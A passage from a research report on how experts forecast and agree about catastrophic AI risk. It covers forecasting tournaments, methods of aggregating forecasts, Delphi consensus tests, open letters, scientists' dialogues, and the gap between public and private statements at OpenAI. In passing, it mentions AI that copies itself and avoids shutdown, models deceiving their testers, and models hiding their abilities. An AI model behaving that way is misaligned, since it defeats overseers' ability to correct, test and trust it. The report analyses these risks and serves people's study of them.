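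Different expectations for the next few years did not explain much of the disagreement either. Participants looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would make them more concerned. The concerned group would be somewhat reassured if years of progress passed without one. But participants expected the answer to one of the top cruxes to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7 for a typical pair.

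The concerned group and the sceptics disagreed more about the long run. Both expected AI to outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, and they gave similar chances of a very bad outcome within 1,000 years, which included large falls in population or well-being as well as extinction. But the concerned group expected most of the danger to come before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the whole period. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

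The two groups disagreed partly because they had different ideas about how the world works. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as large mammals did on most continents after humans reached them. A new experiment would not show which is the right comparison for AI.

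Readers of the project disagreed about what it implies. One argued that a long, complicated argument is probably weak if it fails to persuade intelligent people with a good forecasting record, since most such arguments about the future turn out to be wrong. He added that people who work on AI safety have more reason to be biased, because their work matters enormously if they are right. Another replied that sceptics need only point out that nothing like this has happened before, while anyone who expects a break with history has to explain how it would come about, which usually takes several steps. Both points are reasonable, but the second does not make the long arguments any more likely to be true.

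The result may not apply to experts in general, because the Institute selected people who disagreed strongly. It found the concerned group through staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the project, and through the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common. A panel that included people with estimates of 2% or 5% might have moved further.

Governments could face a similar gap between levels 2 and 3, since officials who accept the same evidence might still give probabilities of catastrophe that differ by a factor of more than 100.

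### LEAP, a panel that repeats its questions

The Forecasting Research Institute's current project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), tracks forecasts over a longer period. According to a summary of its announcement, the Institute plans to survey more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public every month for three years.

In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half the variation in the experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty, expressed as a range of possible values, and about half came from differences between the experts' ranges. Even if every expert had adopted the same forecast, about half the uncertainty would have remained, so agreement would not have given officials a precise answer.

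Most of the panel's early forecasts were far more conservative than AI company heads' warnings that superintelligence was imminent. The experts may have been too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), based on recent benchmark results, that the median expert was substantially underestimating AI progress.

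*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the panel's spring 2026 views on artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that outperforms a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical job. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panel members would agree such a system exists before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The two groups were as close on this question as the concerned and sceptical groups had been on powerful AI in 2023, so forecasters can evidently agree about when AI will become powerful without agreeing about how dangerous it will be.

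LEAP has also had problems with wording. A question in its first report had people choose between slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* criticised the question for offering only these three scenarios. Critics also pointed out that people had to predict how others would later judge AI progress, rather than give their own probability. The Institute revised its report, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. Anyone comparing answers over three years will need to check that the question stayed the same.

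### Does a good short-term record help?

When experts and superforecasters cannot agree, one option is to trust whoever has been right before. The outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions are now known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the 2022 forecasts. Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

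| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI score on MATH, a set of mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI, but this may be because they expect technology in general to advance quickly, rather than because they understand AI better. On climate technology, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. For example, the experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50.

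The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that assumed either no change or a continuation of the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, and they would be poor guides to a danger with no precedent.

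Forecasters' accuracy on these questions also had almost no correlation with their beliefs about existential risk, so accuracy is no basis for preferring the high estimates or the low ones.

The superforecasters' failure to foresee AI progress would count against their low estimates of the risk if those estimates depended on AI improving slowly. But participants in the 2023 project did not consider progress in most AI capabilities a strong crux, and the sceptics already expected powerful AI this century. By their own account, faster progress would give them only a modest reason to worry more. A sceptic who was badly surprised by the Olympiad result might still ask which of her other assumptions came from expecting slow change.

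Even a long record would provide little information about rare catastrophes. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe in the next five years at 10%, another puts it at 0.1%, and an official trusts them equally. If five years pass without a catastrophe, the first forecaster had given that outcome a 90% chance and the second 99.9%. The official should then raise the chance that the second is right from 50% to about 53%. If the catastrophe does happen, the official should be 99% sure that the first forecaster was right, but it will be too late to prevent it.

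The Delphi panel's forecasts will be easier to check, because they covered 24 risks, a short period and a broad definition of catastrophe. Even assuming pragmatic mitigations, the panel's estimates imply that, on average, at least 1.5 of the 24 risks would reach the catastrophic level by late 2030. If none does, the panel will look too worried, but that would not prove it wrong, because the risks may be linked, in which case they would tend to occur together or not at all.

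### Combining forecasts that disagree

If experts do not converge, an official who wants one number has to combine their answers, and the result depends heavily on the method. Suppose four experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1, 1, 10 and 50%. The mean is 15.3%, while the median, halfway between the two middle answers, is 5.5%.

A third method works with odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not:

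odds = p ÷ (1 − p)

The four forecasts become odds of about 0.0010, 0.0101, 0.1111 and 1. Multiplying them together and taking the fourth root gives the geometric mean, about 0.033. Dividing this by one plus itself converts it back into a probability of about 3.2%.

Changing one forecast at a time shows what each method responds to.

| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
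| 0.1, 1, 10, 50% | 15.3% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.1, 1, 10, **90%** | 25.3% | 5.5% | 5.3% |
| **0.001**, 1, 10, 50% | 15.3% | 5.5% | 1.0% |

As in the AI Impacts survey, the mean depends heavily on the most worried people. The geometric mean of odds is very sensitive to the least worried expert, and a single answer of 0% would reduce it to zero. This is a serious drawback when people write 0% to mean "very unlikely". The median doesn't reflect how extreme the highest and lowest answers are, even if one of them is right.

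The best way to combine the forecasts depends on why the experts disagree. If an official thinks one of the four experts is right but has no idea which, each has a 1-in-4 chance and the mean is the correct answer. The geometric mean of odds makes more sense if each expert has seen part of the evidence and the truth probably lies between them. It treats the difference between 0.1% and 1% as about as important as the difference between 1% and 10%. The median is useful when some answers may be careless or strategic. In the tournament, the median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, though the Forecasting Research Institute could test this only on questions whose outcomes are known.

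The choice of averaging method matters most when estimates are far apart. The concerned group's final estimate was 20% and the sceptical group's was 0.12%. With equal weights, the arithmetic mean is about 10%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of 1.7%.

The 272-expert study has already produced more than one kind of figure. Saeri and colleagues report the panel's mean probability of catastrophic harm. *Unmitigated?* (2026), which compares the same panel's judgements with the AI risks that the world's largest companies acknowledge, uses the median and counts severe as well as catastrophic harm. Both choices are legitimate, but someone who saw the two figures side by side could easily think the experts had changed their minds. Governments that wanted a single estimate from an expert panel would have to agree on which harms to count and how to calculate the estimate before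 they saw the answers. Otherwise, a government that disliked the result could calculate a different one from the same experts' answers.

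## When does expert opinion count as a consensus?

The average of a group's opinions does not show whether its members agree. Researchers who run Delphi studies use several tests for agreement. The view that catastrophic risks deserve attention has enough support among AI researchers to pass the looser tests, but their estimates of how likely a catastrophe is differ too much to pass the usual ones.

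### Tests of agreement

In most Delphi studies, researchers declare a consensus when a set percentage of the panel agrees with a statement. According to *Establishing Internationally Accepted Conceptual and Operational Definitions of Social Prescribing*, the plan for a health study, that percentage has ranged from 51% to 100%. Most comparable health studies used 70, 75 or 80%.

Whether AI researchers have a consensus would depend on the cut-off. In AI Impacts' survey, 72% of respondents wanted more research on AI safety. In Field's, 77 or 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Both results would count as a consensus at a cut-off of 70%, only Field's would at 75%, and neither would at 80%. The health researchers set their cut-off at 80% in advance, so they could not pick one that suited their results.

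For ratings and probabilities, researchers often measure the spread of answers instead. The interquartile range is the distance between the lowest and highest answers in the middle half of the panel. On a five-point scale, many studies accept an interquartile range of 1 or less as consensus. *Q sample construction*, a study of opinions about codeine dependence, traces this rule to two older papers that had used half the interquartile range, so their limit would have allowed an interquartile range of 2. Neither paper reported using a five-point scale.

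Another test is whether answers have stopped changing between rounds. *Entrustment in physician-patient communication* combined this test with an 80% rule and a limit on the interquartile range. Its statistical test compares how many people switched towards agreement with how many switched away from it. If ten people switched in each direction, the panel would look perfectly stable even though 20 members had changed their minds. Answers can also be stable because two camps disagree and neither moves. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the worried experts and the sceptics barely changed their views.

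People also tend to approve of reasonable-sounding statements. To allow for this in its panel, *Updating international consensus on best practice in care of the dying* kept an item in the first round only if at least 80% endorsed it, the median rating was at the top of the scale, and the interquartile range was zero. A statement like "AI risk deserves attention" needs a similarly strict test, because few experts would want to reject it.

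### Two panels with the same average

Suppose two panels of 100 experts estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Everyone on panel A says 25%. On panel B, 50 people say 0% and 50 say 50%.

| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 25% | 25% |
| Median | 25% | 25% |
| Interquartile range | 0 points | 50 points |
| Share who put the risk at 10% or more | 100% | 50% |
| Share who put the risk at 50% or less | 100% | 100% |
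| Change between rounds, if nobody moves | None | None |
| Opposed camps | No | Yes |

Nobody on panel B believes the 25% that a newspaper would report. An official given that figure would want to know why the two camps disagree, since one may have evidence the other lacks. Panel A has a consensus, but all 100 members could be making the same mistake.

The table also shows how the wording of a question can create agreement. Everyone on panel B accepts that the risk is no higher than 50%, so an organiser who asked only about that statement could report that the panel was unanimous.

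The interquartile range shows the split on panel B but can miss a smaller group that disagrees. If 80 people say 25% and 20 say 90%, the range is zero because everyone in the middle half gave the same answer. The range can also make small probabilities look closer than they are. Estimates of 0.01% and 1% are less than a percentage point apart but differ by a factor of 100. The safest practice is to publish the full distribution of answers.

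In AI Impacts' latest survey, the middle half of the answers ranged from about 1% to about 25%. That range is too wide to count as a consensus at level 3, on how likely the risk is, even though the answers do not split into two distinct groups.

### Who counts as an expert on AI risk?

Organisers could ask machine-learning researchers, safety researchers, forecasters, or specialists in fields AI might threaten, such as biosecurity. Typical estimates of the risk in the studies range from 10% among AI researchers to 0.12% among the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration, most of whom were superforecasters. Differences in the questions and in how the organisers chose participants explain some of the gap, but a government that consulted only one of these groups would get a very different impression of the danger depending on which one it chose.

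None of the groups is an obvious choice of experts. Machine-learning researchers know how the systems work but may never have studied how societies cope with disasters. Many safety researchers probably chose their field because they were already worried about AI. Forecasters have no track record on events of this kind. A virologist may understand why novices fail in the laboratory but not know what next year's models will be able to teach them.

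Some risks need several kinds of expert at once. Suppose an official divides the risk of a catastrophic AI-assisted biological attack over five years into steps and asks a different specialist about each, assuming the earlier steps have happened:

- A machine-learning researcher gives an 80% chance that a model able to guide a novice becomes freely available.
- A counterterrorism analyst gives a 10% chance that a group tries to use it.
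- A virologist gives a 5% chance that the attempt produces a dangerous pathogen.
- An epidemiologist gives a 50% chance that the outbreak becomes catastrophic.

Multiplying the four estimates gives 0.2%. If the machine-learning researcher had answered every question and guessed 50% for the laboratory step, the result would have been 2%. Loss of control is harder to divide up this way because no established profession has experience of it.

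Specialists also tend to name dangers in their own fields. In Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*, a Romanian summary of a WIRED article, former OpenAI safety specialist Heidy Khlaaf warns about putting AI models in charge of nuclear operations, and Steph Guerra, a biologist at the research organisation RAND, warns about engineered pathogens. The law firm CMS's *We Must Act Now* (2026) reports that more than 200 economists, AI researchers and executives called for immediate preparation for an economic upheaval that could exceed the Industrial Revolution.

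Most of the specialists in the WIRED article thought safeguards were not keeping up with the technology, although they disagreed about AI's future. A broad group may therefore agree that protection is inadequate without agreeing on what people most need protection from.

### Why climate science has a 97% figure

The best-known measure of scientific consensus comes from climate science. *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature* (Cook et al., 2013) classified the abstracts of 11,944 papers published between 1991 and 2011. About two-thirds of the abstracts contained no position on whether humans were causing global warming. Of the rest, 97% supported the view that they were.

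Critics objected that Cook's team had left most of the papers out of the percentage, and that only about a third of all the abstracts endorsed human causation. The economist Richard Tol also disputed how the team had selected and classified the papers, though he agreed that the literature overwhelmingly supported human causation. Cook and colleagues replied that scientists rarely restate what their field takes for granted. They had also asked scientists to classify their own papers based on the full text. Far fewer papers were rated neutral this way, and 97% of those that took a position again endorsed human causation.

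The choice of experts mattered here too. Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman (2009), in *Examining the Scientific Consensus on Climate Change*, asked earth scientists whether human activity was a significant factor in changing global temperatures. About 82% of all respondents said yes, compared with 75 of the 77 who specialised in climate and published mostly on it. Agreement rose with relevant expertise. Safety researchers may likewise worry more than other AI researchers, but it is much harder to tell whether that is because of what they have learned or why they entered the field.

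The climate figure concerns the cause of warming that was already happening. Scientists could accept or reject that cause after comparing measurements with competing explanations. A forecast of an AI catastrophe is a probability, so someone has to decide how high an estimate must be to count as agreement. The forecast also depends on what companies and governments do next. Climate scientists also have less precise answers about the future. In 2021 the IPCC gave a likely range of 2.5–4°C for how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled.

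Counting AI papers the way Cook's team counted climate papers could be badly misleading. Suppose 9,900 of 10,000 machine-learning papers never mention catastrophe, and 95 of the other 100 contain warnings about it. The result would be a "95% consensus", mainly because worried researchers are more likely to raise the subject. A better AI equivalent of the 97% figure would measure agreement on a level 2 claim about existing evidence, such as the claim that some models have deceived their testers in experiments.

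### What a list of signatures can show

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published the one-sentence statement that people now usually cite as evidence of expert concern. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of several leading AI companies signed it.

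Like the governments at Bletchley Park, the signatories named a hazard (level 1) without giving a probability. A researcher who put the chance of extinction at 1 in 200 could sign, since even that risk would justify a great deal of work. Prominent people who issue such warnings disagree about the odds, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Hinton called a 10% chance within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", while Yudkowsky argues that everyone will die if companies build superhuman AI with present methods.

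A signature count also lacks a denominator, the number of people who could have signed. In October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries called for an international body to oversee the containment of AI systems with advanced hacking abilities, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. If all 400 were among the almost 20,000 researchers AI Impacts invited to its latest survey, they would make up about 2% of that group. The other 98% might disagree, or they might agree but dislike the wording, avoid open letters on principle, or never have seen this one.

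Even people who sign the same statement can interpret it differently. In October 2025 more than 1,000 experts and public figures called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost all thinking. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, said it was not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*, reports that faith leaders and celebrities also signed. Their signatures are evidence of broad political appeal rather than expert opinion.

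The signatories wanted the ban to last until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that companies could build superintelligence safely. They did not define that consensus, and the ban might end decades earlier if 51% of experts had to agree than if 90% did. Expert disagreement usually delays regulation, because a minister can demand a consensus on the danger before acting, but under this proposal it would keep the ban in place.

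A month earlier, more than 200 prominent figures had asked governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026, which would be a level 4 agreement. The group agreed that some uses and abilities should be off limits but left governments to negotiate where the lines should be.

The number of signatures matters less than who signed and what they risked by signing. *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, is a good example because its signatories work for frontier AI companies. They asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures a few days later, including one from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

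If 20,000 people were eligible to sign, the 1,324 signatories would be less than 7% of them. The list still shows that some insiders also worry about the pace of AI. They asked only for the ability to slow down, so the list doesn't show that they wanted to do so immediately. Nearly a quarter of the signatories on an early copy of the list, captured in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), were anonymous, perhaps because some feared consequences at work. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter, which would have made signing less risky for their staff.

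### A joint paper and its limits

Co-authors of a scientific paper endorse much more detail than signatories of a letter. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI systems that do AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. Its 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

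Part of their argument depends on *r*, the returns to research effort. As AI improves, it can do more research, but further improvements become harder to find. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, because the extra research more than makes up for the difficulty, and fades if *r* is below 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months.

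However, the limited data suggest that such an explosion would be impossible if research experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest models grow, and Chan and colleagues say it is unclear whether they do. They thus agree on where the evidence is strong and where it is missing (level 2). They also agree on some responses (level 5), such as asking policymakers to consider mandatory reports on how far companies have automated their research. But their main conclusion is that an explosion is possible and deserves urgent attention, which people could accept whether they thought it 5% or 60% likely.

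The paper has the same weakness as an open letter when used as evidence of consensus. Researchers choose co-authors who are willing to defend the argument, so the author list cannot show how many others would have refused to join.

### What the dissenters say

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the October 2026 letter. CNA reports that he sees recent security incidents mainly as engineering failures rather than signs of existential risk. This is partly a disagreement at level 2, since he and the signatories interpret the same events differently. He has also called today's language models a technological dead end.

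Khlaaf objects that people often discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence, while concrete technical dangers need rigorous evaluation. Her warning about nuclear operations shows that she does not consider AI safe. Counting her simply as a sceptic would hide her agreement with the signatories that AI could cause catastrophic failures.

The psychologist Steven Pinker rejects the idea that intelligence is a single quantity that can keep increasing until it becomes superintelligence. He argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the blogger Scott Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense, and that later models will eventually overtake people. Even if Alexander is right about the trend, the need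 for experiments that Pinker describes could still affect how quickly a superhuman system became dangerous.

These objections do not disprove a consensus, because they come from a few prominent dissenters and the share of experts who agree with them is also unknown. Climate science has dissenters too, despite its consensus. Researchers would need to survey a representative sample of experts to find out how common each objection is.

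### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Scientists can also meet and negotiate a text. Bengio, Russell and two prominent Chinese computer scientists, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, convened the first International Dialogue on AI Safety in October 2023. One aim was to build a shared understanding of the risks from advanced AI, according to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists five dialogues so far.

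| Dialogue | What the scientists supported | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, 2023 | Coordinated action against unacceptable risks from uncontrolled AI development | 1, and 5 in general terms |
| Beijing, 2024 | Red lines, including a ban on AI that copies or improves itself without human approval | 4 in outline |
| Venice, 2024 | Emergency preparedness, safety assurance and ways to verify developers' claims | 5 |
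| Shanghai, 2025 | Red lines and research on AI that is safe by design | 5, with a call for 4 |
| London, 2026 | A warning about imminent cyberattacks, and legally binding thresholds | 2, part of 3, and 5 |

The London statement, which Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces in full, comes closer to a shared forecast than any summit declaration. The scientists who signed it expected people outside governments, even those with minimal capacity, to gain "certain state-level cyberattack capabilities within the next year". They also thought significant damage was likely in that time. Others can check this forecast after April 2027, although "certain" is vague and the scientists gave no numerical probability.

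They asked governments and developers to set thresholds for hacking abilities that would trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay. They wanted these rules in a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments. Like the ministers at Seoul, they did not propose a specific threshold.

The scientists' choice of subject probably made agreement easier. Terrorists and criminals threaten both the United States and China, so scientists from both countries could warn about them without accusing either government. An assessment of the two countries' cyberattacks on each other would have been much harder to negotiate.

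Negotiated statements are better evidence of agreement than most open letters, because participants can object to a sentence before they sign. Chinese and Western scientists have agreed on red lines as well as hazards. But the organisers chose the participants, and many of the same people return. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists Yao as a signatory of the Oxford, Beijing and Venice statements, and he also signed in London. As with the two scientific reports, this overlap makes repeated agreement weaker evidence.

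### The Singapore Consensus

The Singapore government has organised a larger exercise on what AI safety researchers should study, a less contentious question. More than 100 people from 11 countries contributed to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), and more than 100 from 13 countries to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Contributors to the 2026 edition included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, and of British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes.

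Agreement on research priorities does not correspond to a single level of the five-level scale. The contributors had to agree that certain hazards deserve study (level 1) and on some of what researchers still do not know (part of level 2). Two people can agree that researchers should measure how much a model helps someone build a biological weapon while expecting opposite results. The contributors also listed agreement on risk thresholds as a priority across every policy area they considered, so they accept that level 4 needs work and do not claim to have reached it.

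Rival companies and countries have good reasons to cooperate on this research. The contributors cite Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but share safety information. A better way to detect whether a model is hiding its abilities could help every developer without giving any of them much commercial advantage.

The 2026 edition also contains forecasts, including its contributors' warning that a major AI-enabled biological attack "may be possible within months or years". "May be possible" fits almost any probability, so the warning is not a level 3 agreement.

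News coverage can make the agreement sound more official than it is. Euronews (2025) wrote that "leaders from 11 countries" had attended the first conference, which could suggest that 11 governments had endorsed the result. The document gives a count of participants, many of them academics and company researchers, and the contributors speak for themselves, not their employers.

The organisers circulated a draft and revised it after several rounds of comments, much as in a Delphi study, but the published account of the process does not report a vote on each priority. The level of support behind the UN Scientific Panel's "broad consensus" is also unclear. In either case, 95% of the participants might have supported a given sentence, or 60% might have supported it while the rest did not object. An anonymous rating of each main claim, published with the full distribution of answers, would show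 how much support each claim had.

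## Do experts and officials say in public what they believe in private?

No published study appears to have compared what AI experts say about the risk in public with what the same experts say in confidence. AI companies have given employees reasons to keep quiet, and some employees told colleagues about their fears long before they told anyone else. But in the few cases where both public and private statements from the same person are available, they describe similar levels of danger and differ mainly on motives and strategy. There is even less evidence about government officials.

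### Why people might hide their views

In 1987 the economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for stating a preference in public that differs from one's private preference because of social pressure. People who do this often have to hide what they know as well. For example, an engineer who claims to be relaxed about a new model can't easily mention an alarming test result.

An AI researcher who sounds worried in public might lose a job, a grant or a government contract. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a review of arguments against worrying about AI, includes the suggestion that researchers should keep their concerns quiet because public discussion could lose the field its funding and bring regulation. It adds that many researchers probably avoid the subject because they associate it with Hollywood films. Loyalty can also keep concerns private, since an employee who admires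 her company may complain to her manager but never to a newspaper.

Pressure can also make people sound more worried than they are. A campaign group that needs donations has a reason to quote the highest estimate it can defend, and a large company might hope that frightened politicians will pass rules its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. A safety researcher who privately puts the risk at 3% might say 10% among colleagues who would find 3% complacent.

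People can also be wrong about what their colleagues think. In pluralistic ignorance, many members of a group hold a view that each believes is rare. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety organised the 2023 extinction statement, described something like this to Kevin Roose of the New York Times that May. He said even AI researchers wrongly thought only a handful of their colleagues were this worried, when "many people privately would express concerns". He had an interest in saying so, and he gave no count. The statement's preface, quoted in AlterNet's *Scientists and tech leaders sign open letter*, gave "common knowledge" as one of the statement's aims, meaning that worried experts would learn how many others were worried too.

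Pluralistic ignorance can end suddenly. Suppose ten employees are all privately worried, but each will speak only after a certain number of colleagues have spoken. The first needs none, the second needs one, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. Once the first speaks, the other nine follow. If the second needs two colleagues instead of one, only the first speaks. The ten are equally worried in both cases, but a journalist would report a revolt in the first and a lone dissenter in the second. Kuran used similar reasoning to explain why revolutions often surprise people.

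### How strong is the evidence?

| Evidence | What it records | Main weakness | Strength as evidence of a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public and confidential estimates from the same people | Both views, on the same question | Nobody appears to have published any | Would be the strongest |
| Emails and diaries from lawsuits | Dated private words | Few people, writing mostly about money and control | Moderate |
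| Company chats and meetings seen by journalists | Private words, usually without names | Journalists see only a selection | Moderate to weak |
| Statements on resignation | Public words from someone with less to lose | People who resign are unusual | Weak |
| Gag terms and anonymous signatures | Pressure to keep quiet | No record of what people would have said | Weak |
| Polls about staying silent | People's own accounts | Depends on who answered | Weak |

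Confidential interviews with researchers could provide some of the missing evidence. Field cites structured interviews in which Vael Gates asked around 100 AI experts to explain their views on the risk. To measure the difference between private and public views, an interviewer would also have to compare each person's answers with their public statements on the same question, and Field mentions no such comparison.

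Surveys give some indication of private opinion, because organisers such as AI Impacts do not publish who gave which answer. Very few people in the London survey that Karanam described named existential risk as their main concern, so the results don't suggest that most researchers are secretly terrified. But the AI Impacts results show more worry among researchers than the views of the field's best-known sceptics would suggest.

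### Private words from the OpenAI lawsuit

The best collection of private statements comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded with Sam Altman and others in 2015. Musk accused his former partners of abandoning OpenAI's charitable mission. The case produced thousands of pages of internal documents, including emails from the months when the founders were deciding what to say in public.

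The clearest comparison is between Altman's public and private statements in 2015. In a February blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". On 25 May he wrote privately to Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". He wrote that it would therefore be "good for someone other than Google to do it first", and proposed a project in which the technology would belong to the world.

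The two statements are consistent. Altman did not privately dismiss a danger he warned of in public, or hide a greater fear. The private email added a competitive strategy.

Altman's emails also contain evidence that strategy affected when he spoke. On 24 June 2015 he told Musk that the right plan for a letter on regulation was to release it once their new lab was under way. He offered to leave Musk's name off and expected more people to support the letter after its release. Altman may have believed what it said, but readers would not have known that he had timed it to suit the lab he was about to start.

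The founders' public and private statements differed more on whether to share their research. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) quotes an interviewer who asked, when they launched OpenAI in December 2015, whether a villain could use AI that was available to everyone. Altman answered that many AI systems would work to stop the occasional bad actor. The article argued that making AI available to everyone could be disastrous if AI improved very quickly, and a critic sent it to Musk.

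Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director at the time, replied on 2 January 2016 that as they got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He wrote that everyone should benefit from the finished technology, but that OpenAI did not have to share the science. Musk answered "Yup". OpenAI (2024) quoted this exchange in its public response to the lawsuit, to show that Musk had never expected the company to give everything away. The main text of that response left out the end of Sutskever's sentence, which said that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short term "for recruitment purposes".

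The founders disclosed part of this plan. In March 2016 Greg Brockman, another co-founder, drafted an answer for a Wired article. He wrote that giving away research was best for now, but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. Musk approved the wording, which left out the recruitment motive. The gap between their public and private statements concerned reasons and policy (level 5), and neither man gave a probability of catastrophe (level 3).

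Most of the other documents are less useful here. The lines from Brockman's private diary in Deccan Herald's *OpenAI trial* are about escaping Musk's control. O'Brien (2026) found in *Could anything but profit steer AI?* that the evidence mainly revealed private arguments about the cost of building AI and who would lead OpenAI.

The trial did not settle which side's account of the founders' motives was true. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers made clear early on that she did not want a debate over AI's dangers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict, as reported in OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Lawyers on both sides chose documents to win an argument about money and promises, so the emails are not a fair sample of what the founders thought about risk.

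### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, revealed the terms that OpenAI had given departing employees (reproduced in Willison, 2024). The agreement barred them from ever criticising the company or acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity (shares they had already earned), which for many people was probably worth millions of dollars.

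Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it, according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Within a week the company told former staff it would not cancel their equity if they spoke out. It also released most of them from the ban on criticism, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

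The terms make silence hard to interpret. A former employee who never criticised OpenAI may have had no criticism, or may have stayed silent because several million dollars were at stake. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online discussion, tried to address this by collecting statements from former staff about whether the terms bound them. People who were free to criticise the company could say so, which made other people's silence more informative.

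Some of the replies suggest that the terms silenced people less than their wording implied. One person who had signed recalled assuming that OpenAI could not possibly mean to sue people for saying something true and reasonable. They were also fairly sure it had never occurred to them that the company could take back their equity, in which case that threat could not have affected what they said. Others may have read the agreement more carefully.

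### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns to anyone except the companies that might be failing to address them. They added that whistleblower laws offered little help, because these mostly cover illegal acts and many AI risks were not yet regulated.

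They asked companies to make four commitments:

- not to enforce bans on criticism about risk, or punish critics through their equity;
- to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- to let employees discuss risks openly, as long as they protected trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who went public with confidential information about risk after other routes had failed.

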